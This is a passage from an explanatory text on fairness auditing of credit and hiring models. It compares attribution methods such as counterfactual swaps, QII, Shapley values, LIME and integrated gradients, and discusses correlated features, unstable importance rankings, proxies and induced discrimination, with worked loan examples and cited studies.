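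The last point is true of a change in the world. If a candidate had belonged to the other group from birth, and group affects only the test's error, the test score would have been 10 points higher and the formula would have added 10 points less. The prediction would have been the same, so the formula satisfies counterfactual fairness. But a counterfactual swap, which changes the group and leaves the test score alone, moves the prediction by the full 10 points. Two candidates who both score 100 get predictions of 110 and 100 only because their groups differ, so the formula seems to use group in any reasonable sense of "using a feature".

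In the earlier benchmark, Wilming and colleagues distinguish features that influence a model, which in a linear model are those with non-zero weights, from features that are statistically related to the outcome. A suppressor belongs only to the first set. A large weight on it is therefore sound evidence that the model uses it directly, but no evidence that the groups differ in ability or that the formula treats the group with A = 1 badly. Here the formula adds back the points that the test took away from that group.

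### Equally accurate models

In the lender's case, any weights on A and D that add up to 0.5 fit the records almost equally well. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2019) proposes a way to measure this freedom. It defines *model reliance* by comparing a model's error before and after shuffling one feature's values among people. (This is a change in error, whereas "reliance" has so far meant a change in output.) *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance among all models of a given kind whose error is within a chosen margin of the best.

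If the true weights are again 0.25 each, linear formulas in A and D whose mean squared error is at most 0.25% above the minimum can give A a weight anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.76. Shuffling A doesn't change the error of a formula that gives it zero weight, but it raises the squared error of the formula that depends on it most by about 10%. Model class reliance on ethnicity therefore runs from roughly zero to 10%, and a lender could end up with a formula anywhere in that range without noticing a difference in accuracy.

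If the top of the range is low, no accurate model of that kind depends much on the feature, and if the bottom is high, every accurate one does. When the range is wide and starts at zero, as here, a lender can't defend a weight on ethnicity by saying that accuracy required it.

### When a ranking is a coin flip

In May 2026, Caraker and colleagues used this freedom to derive an impossibility theorem about rankings of features by importance. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. It is *stable* if it stays the same for every model that the training process might produce, and *complete* if it ranks every pair of features without ties. If the attributions of two such models order some pair of features in opposite ways, no ranking can have all three properties.

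The proof takes four lines, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models, and the ranking is then unfaithful to one of them. The theorem is therefore close to a restatement of its assumption, and the interesting question is when two such models exist. The paper argues that they must if the features are correlated and interchangeable in their relation to the outcome, the training method has no built-in preference between them, and training involves some randomness. Without randomness, retraining gives the same ranking unless something else changes. XGBoost, a popular program that combines many small decision trees into a model, produced identical rankings in 50 runs on the same data when every run used all the rows and columns.

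How often two features swap ranks between trained models depends on how much they differ in importance. Let Δ be the average gap between the two features' attributions across retrained models and σ the standard deviation of that gap. If the gap follows a bell curve, the less common order appears in a share Φ(−Δ/σ) of models, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That share is 50% when Δ is zero, 16% when Δ equals σ and about 2% when Δ is twice σ. Correlation makes σ large, but the order is unstable only if Δ is small relative to σ. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons, while another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance swapped in only 2%. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, and none of them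 was unstable.

The paper's headline figure comes from a survey of 77 public datasets. For each one, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds, ranked the features by their average SHAP values, and checked the order of pairs with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if at least one such pair appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. They found that 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

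A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair, so the figure doesn't mean that two thirds of rankings are unreliable. The paper calls the figure a lower bound because a test with 20 models would detect a pair with a true rate of 10% only about a third of the time. However, by the same calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable by luck, and a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs has many chances for this to happen. Real pairs are also more stable than the theory predicts. Among 674 correlated pairs with Δ less than half of σ, the formula predicted an average rate of 40%, but the measured rate was 18%.

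Suppose an auditor looks at one trained model and reports a problem if a proxy for race, such as postcode, gets a higher attribution than a legitimate feature, such as income. If the two features are strongly correlated and nearly equal in importance, the auditor has about a 50% chance of reporting a problem. Two auditors who each train their own copy of the model will disagree about half the time.

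The paper's abstract describes such audits as "provably unreliable under collinearity", but its theorem covers only correlated pairs of nearly equal importance, and how nearly equal they must be is uncertain. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the two features' true effects, the rate was 48% in one of the paper's experiments and zero in another. Even when the result is a coin flip, each auditor may have described a model correctly, because the two examined different models. The result depends on which model the lender happened to train. An audit of the deployed model still holds for that model, though it may not hold for next year's version.

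When features are correlated, chance can affect the reason an applicant receives for a refusal. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and compared the main reason for refusal across them. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on the model.

The paper proposes retraining the model many times, averaging the attributions, and reporting a tie where two features remain indistinguishable. In simulated data, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals among correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. Reducing the rate for a given pair to 5% takes about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models. That is 11 models if Δ is half of σ, but about 120 for the closest pair in the breast cancer data. With 25 models, that pair still changed places 30% of the time. The paper reports no reversals for the pair with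 50 models, but only 50 had been trained, so there may have been just one average to compare with itself.

Training 25 models takes 25 times as much computation as training one, which is trivial for a small credit model but prohibitive for a very large one. The average also describes what the training process tends to produce, rather than the particular model that evaluates applicants. If the deployed model puts all its weight on ethnicity and none on the district, averaging over 25 retrained versions will make the two features look about equally important.

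## How do attribution methods measure reliance on a sensitive feature?

We can read the weight on ethnicity (A), 0.5, directly from the loan formula. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees has no single number like that, because A can affect each applicant differently. Attribution methods run the model on altered inputs, or measure how steeply its output changes as each input changes, and turn the results into one number per input. The loan formula is a good test for these methods because we already know how it uses A.

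### Replacing one input

A counterfactual swap takes two runs of the model f on one applicant's inputs x:

swap = f(x with A = 1) − f(x with A = 0)

As before, the loan formula gives 0.5 for every applicant.

Swapping A can also reveal influence that a comparison of groups would miss. Suppose a lender approves minority applicants with even house numbers and majority applicants with odd ones. Both groups have the same approval rate, yet swapping A reverses every decision. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) calls this kind of influence masked disparity.

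*Occlusion* replaces an input with a fixed default and subtracts the new output from the original. In an image, the default might be a grey patch. Ethnicity has no blank value, so the examiner has to pick a group as the default. With A = 0 as the default, the attribution to A is 0.5 for minority applicants and 0 for everyone else.

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, replace the input with a random draw from the population instead. For a score, their measure (QII for short) is

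QII of A = average of [f(x) − f(x with A drawn at random)].

A tenth of applicants have A = 1, so the random draw averages 0.1. The result is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45 for minority applicants and 0.5 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.05 for everyone else. For decisions, QII is the probability that the random draw changes the outcome. The lender refuses the minority applicant on $50,000 only because of A, and nine draws in ten change A to 0, so this applicant's QII is 90%. The average over all applicants is about 4% if both groups have the incomes and debt ratios assumed earlier for the minority, even though the lender refuses about 24% of minority applicants because of A.

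Datta and colleagues tested QII on models that predict arrests from a survey of young Americans. In a logistic regression that included gender, randomly replacing gender's values changed 13.5% of predictions. When they retrained the model without gender, its QII was necessarily zero, but the correlation between gender and the predictions fell only from 0.265 to 0.253. As *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) explains, QII measures explicit use of a feature, not indirect use through correlated features.

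*Permutation importance* shuffles A among applicants, which also gives each of them a random value, but it records errors instead of outputs:

importance of A = average error after shuffling A − average error before.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that, for a least-squares formula and squared errors, a feature's permutation importance equals twice its squared weight times its variance. In the loan formula, the importance is 0.045 for ethnicity, 0.405 for the debt ratio and 0.5 for income.

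Permutation importance can miss plain prejudice because it measures changes in error. Suppose ethnicity is unrelated to income, debt ratio and missed payments, and a lender who dislikes the minority adds a penalty of 0.5 to their scores by hand. Shuffling ethnicity only moves the unjustified penalty from some applicants to others, so the average squared error stays the same. The importance of ethnicity is therefore zero, even though swapping an applicant's ethnicity would change their score by 0.5.

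### Shapley values

Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that work together. Datta and colleagues give the example of a rule that selects only people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing age alone or income alone makes no difference, but changing both does. One of their models predicted income from US census data. For more than half of 19,537 people, randomly replacing any one input could not change the model's result.

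Shapley values deal with this by revealing the applicant's inputs one at a time. The calculation starts from the average output over everyone. After each step, it averages the output again, with the revealed inputs fixed at the applicant's values and the others drawn from the population, and credits the change to the input just revealed. It then repeats this for every possible order and takes the average:

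Shapley value of A = average over all orders of [v(S and A) − v(S)],

where S is the set of inputs revealed before A and v is the average output at that point.

Suppose a lender refuses minority applicants who earn less than $40,000 and approves everyone else. A tenth of applicants belong to the minority, and 30% of each group earn less than $40,000, so the overall refusal rate is 3%. For a minority applicant on $30,000, the steps are:

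| Order | Ethnicity's contribution | Income's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity first | 3% to 30%: 27 points | 30% to 100%: 70 points |
| Income first | 10% to 100%: 90 points | 3% to 10%: 7 points |
| Average | 58.5 points | 38.5 points |

The two averages add up to 97 points, the difference between this applicant's 100% chance of refusal and the 3% average. Changing either input alone would have reversed the decision, so swapping them one at a time assigns full responsibility to each, while Shapley values divide it between them.

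The Shapley value comes from a theory of how to divide a game's winnings among its players. It is the only attribution that meets all four conditions listed in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024). The attributions must add up to the total, inputs that never contribute must get zero, inputs that always contribute equally must get the same amount, and the attributions for two combined games must be the sum of those for each game. Datta and colleagues find the last condition hard to justify for models. They replace it with a more natural one, that an input's value can't fall if all its contributions rise, and arrive at the same formula.

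In the loan formula the order makes no difference. Each input gets its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so A gets 0.45 for minority applicants and −0.05 for the others. To summarise a whole model, analysts usually average the absolute values, as Cesaro and Cozman (2019) do in *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability*. For ethnicity this gives

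0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.09,

compared with about 0.40 for income and 0.36 for the debt ratio if those follow bell curves. Ethnicity is in last place because the group is small, just as it was after standardising. Averaging within each group and subtracting brings back the full penalty, 0.45 − (−0.05) = 0.5, and Cesaro and Cozman calculate that difference too.

Shapley values are more useful for explaining a single case. One man in the arrest data, whom Datta and colleagues call Mr. Z, had no history of drug use or smoking, but their model still predicted an arrest. His Shapley values showed that race, age and gender contributed most to that prediction.

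The main practical drawback is computing time. Each extra input doubles the number of sets to evaluate, so 20 inputs give about a million. Software therefore evaluates only a sample of them. Even so, Datta and colleagues needed 7 seconds to produce a report on one person for a logistic regression, and 42 minutes for a slower type of model.

### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME approximates the model near one applicant with a weighted sum of the features. It creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on each, and fits the sum to the outputs, usually with a penalty on large weights. The fitted weights are the attributions. For the loan formula, LIME gives A a weight of about 0.5 for every applicant, or a little less because of the penalty. The meaning of "near" is less clear for a 0/1 feature. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques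 and colleagues (2022) made their copies by adding random noise to every input. Adding noise to A would create applicants with ethnicity values such as 0.8 or 1.3, although A can only be 0 or 1.

*Integrated gradients* compares the applicant with a chosen reference case, the *baseline*. It moves in a straight line from the baseline's inputs to the applicant's and measures the slope of the output with respect to A along the way:

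attribution of A = (applicant's A − baseline's A) × average slope.

In the loan formula, the slope is always 0.5. With A = 0 in the baseline, minority applicants get an attribution of 0.5 and everyone else gets 0. The method needs a model whose output changes smoothly enough to have slopes, so it suits neural networks but not decision trees, whose output moves in jumps. It also runs the model on inputs that describe people partway between two ethnic groups.

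| Method | Question | Result for minority applicants | Result for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual swap | How does this applicant's score differ between A = 1 and A = 0? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion, default A = 0 | How far is the score from what it would be with the default? | 0.5 | 0 |
| QII | How far is the score from what it would be with a random A? | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Shapley value | How much of the gap between this score and the average is due to A? | 0.45 | −0.05 |
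| Integrated gradients, baseline A = 0 | How much of the gap between this score and the baseline's is due to A? | 0.5 | 0 |
| LIME | What weight does A have in a simple formula that imitates the model nearby? | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Permutation importance | How much do the model's errors grow if A is scrambled? | 0.045 for the whole model | |

### Breaking or keeping correlations

To compute a Shapley value, the examiner has to fill in values for the inputs not yet revealed. The *correlation-breaking* version, also called interventional or marginal, draws them from the whole population. The *correlation-keeping* version, also called observational or conditional, draws them only from people who share the values revealed so far. If the inputs are unrelated, the two versions give the same result.

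Suppose a score equals x₁, the length of an applicant's credit history, and doesn't use age, which is the sensitive feature A here. Both are standardised, so they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The average score is 0. If we reveal age first, the correlation-keeping version moves the expected score from 0 to ρA, because older people tend to have longer histories. If we reveal x₁ first, age adds nothing. The average over the two orders is

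attribution of A = (ρA + 0)/2 = ρA/2.

In the correlation-breaking version, revealing age never changes the expected score, so age gets an attribution of zero. Suppose the correlation between age and credit history is 0.6, and an applicant's age is two standard deviations above average and their credit history is one above. The score is 1, and the correlation-keeping version attributes 0.6 of that to age, which the model never sees, and 0.4 to credit history.

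Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider such results a plain mistake. They distinguish a person's true characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Age and credit history may affect each other in complicated ways in the world, but only the inputs cause the program's output, so we can change one input and leave the rest alone. They therefore favor the correlation-breaking version. The original SHAP paper had defined Shapley values with correlations kept and used the correlation-breaking calculation only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and warn against attempts to "improve" it.

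Rozenfeld, who works at the bank Capital One, adds that with two inputs, such as age and credit history, the correlation-keeping value is the average of two values, one calculated as if age affects credit history and the other as if credit history affects age. The method makes both causal assumptions based only on a correlation.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend keeping correlations. Two models that give the same output for every realistic person can have quite different correlation-breaking values, because calculating those values also involves running the models on unrealistic people. A developer can retrain a model so that its correlation-breaking value for sex is zero while its predictions on real data hardly change. They also built artificial data in which outliers differed from normal cases only because their first five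 features broke the usual correlations. The correlation-breaking version failed to rank those five features highest for about a quarter of outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds when there was more. The correlation-keeping version made far fewer errors.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020) think that whether to break or keep the correlations among features depends on the purpose. They trained a model of loan default on Lending Club data, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, and replaced the top-ranked ones with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the correlation-breaking ranking. They then simulated patients' responses to a drug that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. The correlation-keeping ranking found more of the right genes, because their sparse model had dropped some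 genes that were correlated with ones it kept.

Some of these tests favour one version by design. The loan test reset inputs one at a time, which is almost what the correlation-breaking version measures, so that version was likely to do better. Janzing and colleagues also report that correlation-breaking values were more accurate in simulations, but they measured accuracy against weight × (value − average), which is the correlation-breaking value itself.

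For an audit, the difference is easiest to see in the two lasso formulas from the previous section, one with a weight of 0.5 on ethnicity and the other with a weight of 0.5 on the district. For a minority borrower who lives in the district, the Shapley values are:

| Formula | Breaking: ethnicity | Breaking: district | Keeping: ethnicity | Keeping: district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses ethnicity | 0.45 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
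| Uses district | 0 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

An auditor looking for direct use of ethnicity should use the version that breaks correlations, because only that version clearly separates the two formulas. The correlation-keeping values are nearly the same for both formulas, as are the scores the formulas give almost all borrowers. A positive correlation-keeping value therefore can't prove that the lender put ethnicity into the formula, but it can show that the score depends on information correlated with ethnicity. Chen and colleagues suggest using these values to look for reliance on a sensitive feature that the developers left out, though they admit that simpler tools, such as checking correlations, can do that too.

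*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which splits the effect of A into a direct part and a part that passes through other inputs. To use it, the auditor has to specify which inputs affect which others, and people seldom agree about that when race is involved.

### Impossible applicants

Shuffling one column of a dataset can produce people who could not exist. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. The model's training data contains no such cases, so its output for them may be nonsense.

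Borgonovo and colleagues show how severe this problem can be, using 506 records of Boston house prices in thousands of dollars. They fitted a regression with interactions between every pair of features, and it predicted prices well. For one house with a price of 8.8, the model predicted 6.0, but SHAP gave the local tax rate an attribution of 448. SHAP calculated that figure by running the model on unrealistic versions of the house, one of which had a predicted price of −1,000. Permutation importance had the same problem. It ranked a zoning feature as the most important, with a value of about 220, but that value fell to 0.72 when the researchers allowed only realistic shuffles. Random forests, which average many decision trees, were much less sensitive to this problem.

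Their repair converts the data to a bell-curve scale, predicts each feature from the others, and shuffles only the part that the prediction leaves unexplained. This keeps the artificial people plausible, but it changes what the method measures. Suppose missed payments do depend on ethnicity with a weight of 0.5, and that ethnicity and district match for 990 of the 1,000 borrowers, as before. Ordinary shuffling gives ethnicity an importance of 0.045. Shuffling it only among borrowers from the same district gives about 0.005, although every minority borrower still has 0.5 added to their score. The repaired measure captures only what ethnicity adds to the other inputs, so an auditor could easily overlook direct use of a feature that has a close proxy.

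Rozenfeld regards unrealistic inputs as a practical problem that better data and better models can reduce, but considers treating correlation as causation a mistake in principle. Frye and colleagues see unrealistic inputs as the clearest reason to avoid breaking correlations. The problem hardly affects the plain loan formula, which adds 0.5 to a minority applicant's score however odd the other inputs are. It can be serious for a flexible model, even when the inputs come from swaps. Swapping the group of a minority borrower from the district creates a majority borrower from the district, and the lender has records of only five such borrowers.

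### The choice of baseline

Several of these methods measure a feature's effect relative to a baseline that the examiner chooses. If the baseline for integrated gradients has A = 0, minority applicants get a penalty of 0.5 and majority applicants get nothing. If it has A = 1, minority applicants get nothing and majority applicants get a bonus of 0.5. Shapley values use the average applicant as the baseline, so they depend on who applies. If the minority made up half of all applicants, the minority penalty would be 0.25 instead of 0.45, and the majority bonus would be 0.25 instead of 0.05.

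The formula is the same in every case, and the two groups' attributions always differ by 0.5. An auditor can avoid most of the trouble by reporting that difference. A specific complaint may also suggest a baseline. If someone wants to know why their result differed from a particular other person's, Datta and colleagues recommend using the other person's inputs as the baseline.

With more complicated models, the baseline can affect how informative the result is. Bilodeau and colleagues tried integrated gradients with two baselines, one with every feature at its average and one with every feature at its minimum. The average generally did worse, but they found no way to tell in advance which baseline would suit a given task.

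### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that some attributions can't reliably show how a model responds to a feature. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a given person and its average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use a different feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

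The theorem also has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the person's value, and the baseline must include values further away. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour of interest near this person with simple bends elsewhere, which moderately large neural networks can do. If both hold, then for any two ways the model might respond near this person, such as rising with the feature and falling with it, no test based only on the attribution can be guaranteed to tell them apart better than random guessing.

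An attribution that compares a person's prediction with the average prediction depends partly on how the model treats people very different from that person. Suppose an insurer sets premiums by age alone. Everyone between 40 and 60 pays $100, and the average premium over all ages is also $100. For a 50-year-old, age gets an attribution of 100 − 100 = 0. If the insurer raises premiums for people over 80 until the average is $120, the attribution becomes −20, although nothing has changed for anyone near 50. The attribution would also be zero if premiums rose steeply around age 50 but a 50-year-old happened to pay exactly the average.

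This result covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues found that for a very simple family of curves with random coefficients, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tables of data and three sets of images, then tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple slopes did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

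The theorem as stated doesn't cover a 0/1 feature such as ethnicity, though the paper suggests it should hold for features with more than a few distinct values, which would normally include age. But Shapley values can fail in a similar way for 0/1 features if the model has interactions. In the earlier formula, where the effect of A is 1.5 − 0.02 × income, suppose incomes average $100,000 and are unrelated to ethnicity. A minority applicant on $50,000 has 0.5 added to their score. If we reveal ethnicity first, its contribution is −0.45, because A lowers the score at the average income. If we reveal income first, ethnicity's contribution is +0.45. The Shapley value is the average of the two, which is zero, so an auditor who relied on it would miss the penalty.

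Most attribution methods are right about linear models, and the slope reliably shows the effect of very small changes in a feature. More generally, an examiner can run the model many times with different values of the feature and compare the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to find a meaningful sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. If ethnicity is coded as 0 or 1, the examiner can check whether the output changes with two runs per applicant, which is the same as a counterfactual swap.

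### A recent comparison on tabular data

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared five methods on artificial tables with 5,000 rows and 20 features, most of them pure noise. Because Katakam wrote the rules that generated the outcomes, the correct attributions were available for each row. The figures below are rank correlations with those attributions, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Linear rule | Nonlinear rule | Rule with interactions |
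|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Input × slope | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

LIME fits a linear formula, so it did well on the linear rule, as expected, but it did worst on the others. When the rule included interactions, SHAP assigned about half of its total attribution to noise features, and LIME assigned 63%.

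AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method, so its lead needs independent confirmation. The scores may also understate the accuracy of the other methods, because Katakam derived the correct answers from the rules, not from the trained networks. The networks fitted their training data perfectly, including random errors in the outcomes, so they may have used some of the noise features. If they did, an attribution to noise could describe the network accurately.

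On two real datasets, about incomes and credit card defaults, Katakam removed the features that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and found that the loss of accuracy was nearly the same for all five methods. The methods may therefore identify roughly the same features as important overall but produce quite different explanations for the same applicant.

### What a swap holds fixed

A counterfactual swap of race compares a real minority applicant with an imaginary majority applicant who has the same income, debts and address. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu object that race partly consists in such things and can't be changed alone. Their objection therefore applies to every swap of race.

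Even people who think of race as a separate trait can object that the same record can mean different things in the two groups. If employers underpay the minority, a minority applicant earning $50,000 may have more skill and experience than a majority applicant with the same income. Holding income fixed would then mean comparing a stronger worker with a weaker one, and giving both the same score would not obviously treat them equally.

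Janzing and colleagues' distinction partly answers this objection. A swap changes an entry in a computer's input, which doesn't require a theory of race. If changing the entry from 1 to 0 turns a refusal into an approval, the program used the entry. The objection has more force against the claim that the applicant would have got the loan if they had belonged to the majority, since that depends on what else in their life would have been different.

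The two claims are harder to distinguish when a model reads text and has no field for ethnicity. The examiner has to change words that signal ethnicity, usually a name. But a name can also suggest an age, a religion or a social class, and any of these may have caused a change in the output. Using many names from each group helps, provided the two lists don't also differ in those respects.

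## Can a model be unfair when the sensitive feature has no weight?

Suppose the lender removes ethnicity (A) from its loan formula. The formula no longer uses ethnicity directly, so a counterfactual swap of A doesn't change anyone's score. But the two groups can still get different average scores, because they may differ in income and debt.

The earlier formula for the gap in average scores has the same form for any linear model, because the constant drops out when we subtract one group's average from the other's:

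group gap = weight on A + sum of (weight × group difference) over the other inputs.

Say that minority applicants earn $10,000 less than the others on average and have debt ratios 0.05 higher. The gap is then

0.5 + (−0.02) × (−10) + 3 × 0.05 = 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85.

Crossing out A's term removes the 0.5 and leaves a gap of 0.35.

### Retraining without the sensitive feature

A lender would more likely delete the ethnicity column from its records and train a new model. A model trained without the column is called *blind*, and one trained with it is called *aware*.

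Suppose the records also contain each applicant's postcode, type of phone and usual supermarket. These inputs had zero weight in the aware formula because they didn't improve its predictions once it had ethnicity, income and debt ratio. But a linear regression of A on all the remaining inputs has an R² of 0.4, so together they account for 40% of the variance in A.

The aware formula describes missed payments as

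missed payments = constant + 0.5 A − 0.02 × income + 3 × debt ratio + error.

Least squares chooses the weights so that the error is uncorrelated with every input. The blind formula can still use income and debt ratio as before, and none of its inputs helps to predict the error, so all it lacks is 0.5 A. The best replacement is 0.5 Â, where Â is the best linear prediction of A from the remaining inputs:

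blind score = constant − 0.02 × income + 3 × debt ratio + 0.5 Â.

The gap in Â between the groups equals the covariance of Â with A, divided by the variance of A. Since the part of A that Â misses is uncorrelated with Â, that covariance is just the variance of Â. The gap in Â is therefore the variance of Â divided by the variance of A, which is R². The gap in the blind score is

0.35 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55.

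To see what this means for decisions, take the earlier cut-off of 2.5, and let the minority average $60,000 and a debt ratio of 0.35, and the majority $70,000 and 0.30. If scores in each group follow bell curves with the same spread as before, the lender refuses roughly these shares:

| Formula | Gap in average score | Minority refused | Majority refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 0.85 | 41% | 7% |
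| Aware, with A's term crossed out | 0.35 | 17% | 7% |
| Blind, retrained | 0.55 | 27% | 7% |

Part of the penalty returns through proxies. Each input's weight changes by 0.5 times its weight in Â, so an input that helps to predict ethnicity gains weight even if it had none before. In the example from the section on correlated features, 95 of 100 minority borrowers live in one district, but only 5 of 900 majority borrowers do. If the district's weight is zero in the aware formula, it rises to 0.47 in the blind one. The five majority borrowers who live there then get nearly the whole penalty, and the five minority borrowers who live elsewhere avoid it.

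How much of the penalty returns after retraining depends on R², which measures how well the other inputs predict ethnicity. The district predicts it with an R² of 0.89. Income and debt ratio alone would have an R² of only about 0.02, so a lender with no other inputs would get a gap of 0.36 after retraining, almost the same as after crossing out the term. Collecting more data about applicants usually raises R², even when that isn't the purpose.

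The same calculation explains the false gap of 9 points that appeared when the employer with the biased test dropped group membership. The test predicts membership with an R² of 0.1, so the gap moved from zero to −10 + 10 × 0.1 = −9.

These results are exact for least squares but only approximate for logistic regression. A neural network or a collection of decision trees can combine inputs in ways that reveal more about ethnicity than the linear R² suggests.

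### Induced discrimination and a remedy

Grabowicz and colleagues call this effect *induced discrimination*. In their example, clerks set interest rates by salary but also charge white applicants less. A formula trained on those rates with race included reproduces the clerks' rule. If race is left out, the formula puts weight on zip code instead, in proportion to the correlation between zip code and race. The result resembles redlining, in which banks denied loans to racial groups because of where they lived. This can happen without anyone intending it, and even if race doesn't affect where people live, as long as race and zip code are correlated.

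Their remedy is to train the model with the sensitive feature and then average that feature out. For the loan formula, the lender would score each applicant as

0.9 × f(x with A = 0) + 0.1 × f(x with A = 1),

using the two groups' shares of the population. Everyone then has 0.05 added to their score, whatever their ethnicity, and the gap is 0.35. In a linear formula this amounts to crossing out A's term and adjusting the constant, but the averaging also works for models that have no separate term to cross out. Pope and Sydnor proposed a similar method for regressions in 2011.

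Averaging is somewhat less accurate than retraining, because the retrained formula uses proxies to recover some of the information in A. If the aware formula's errors have a variance of 1, retraining raises the mean squared error by 1.35% and averaging raises it by 2.25%. In this example, keeping the proxies' weights at zero makes the lender's mean squared error less than 1% higher than it would be with retraining.

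Grabowicz and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which two inputs and the protected feature all affected the outcome. As they increased the correlation between the first input and the protected feature, a blind logistic regression gave that input more influence. The averaged model kept the input's influence steady and had a smaller gap in decision rates than the blind model.

On three real datasets, covering reoffending, credit and income, most of the rival methods for making models fairer had smaller gaps in decision rates than the averaged model. However, those methods either used the protected feature directly or changed the influence of inputs correlated with it, and they were significantly less accurate. The averaged model is designed to preserve the influence of the other inputs, so it was bound to do well by that measure. A regulator who cares mainly about equal decision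 rates might prefer one of the rivals.

However, forcing equal rates can make a model rely on an irrelevant input. In another artificial dataset, one input had no effect on the outcome but was correlated with the protected feature. As the correlation grew, methods that had to equalise the groups' results gave this input more influence, because it helped them offset the gap between groups that a relevant input created.

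The remedy also assumes that the weight on A should be removed. That is clearly true for the clerks, since the weight measures their favouritism. But the lender's formula predicts missed payments, and its weight of 0.5 may reflect something missing from the records, such as savings or relatives who can help with a payment. A proxy that gains weight after retraining may also reflect savings. The law may forbid using ethnicity as a stand-in for savings, but it is harder to decide whether it should also forbid using a postcode.

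### How well can a lender's data reveal race?

*The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) examines these questions with a simulated mortgage lender. The data came from a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston survey of about 3,000 mortgage applications made in 1990, with around 40 facts about each borrower and loan. The survey didn't record whether the loans later defaulted, so Gillis simulated defaults by fitting a model that predicted lenders' approvals without using race, then adjusting it to match a realistic default rate. The simulated lender trained its own model on 2,000 applicants and used it to predict default for 2,000 others.

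Gillis measured how well the other inputs could recover a protected characteristic with the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen member of a group gets a higher predicted probability of membership than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.84 for being above the median age and 0.9 for being married. The mortgage inputs also predicted whether a borrower was Black, and according to Gillis they did so better than zip-code areas, the standard example of a proxy. (The article prints 0.79 for the mortgage inputs and 0.86 for the areas, so it may have swapped the two numbers.)

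The lender's model still predicted higher default risks for minority applicants when race wasn't an input. Gillis then also removed the ten inputs most correlated with race. The difference between the groups' median predicted risks shrank but didn't disappear, partly because many inputs that are each weakly related to race can together reveal a lot about it. Some of the shrinkage had nothing to do with race, because the model had fewer inputs with which to distinguish between borrowers of any kind, so all its predictions moved closer together.

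Race played no separate part in generating the simulation's defaults, so the proxies had no weight on race to absorb at the prediction stage. The simulation therefore can't show how much such absorption contributes to a gap. The gap it found must reflect differences in the groups' other inputs, including any effects that lenders' decisions in 1990 had already had on those inputs. In the loan example, this gap corresponds more closely to the 0.35 than to the 0.20 that retraining adds. That makes its persistence less surprising, but it is still a problem for anyone who expects a blind model to produce equal results.

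Gillis also distinguishes characteristics that matter only as signs of something else from those that matter in themselves. Race may predict default only because it is correlated with wealth, so better data on wealth should make reconstructing race less useful for prediction. But age may affect future income directly. In that case, better data helps a blind model reconstruct age more accurately, and it becomes nearly the same as an aware one.

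Banning proxies as well is difficult, because most of the inputs that lenders use are correlated with some protected characteristic. Even a zip code contains relevant information, such as whether local house prices are falling. Allowing only traditional inputs could also keep some people from borrowing. In 2010, about 11% of American adults had no credit record and another 8% had a record too thin or too old to score. Newer data, such as rent payments, could help some of them get loans. Gillis concludes that regulators should test a model's results instead of its inputs.

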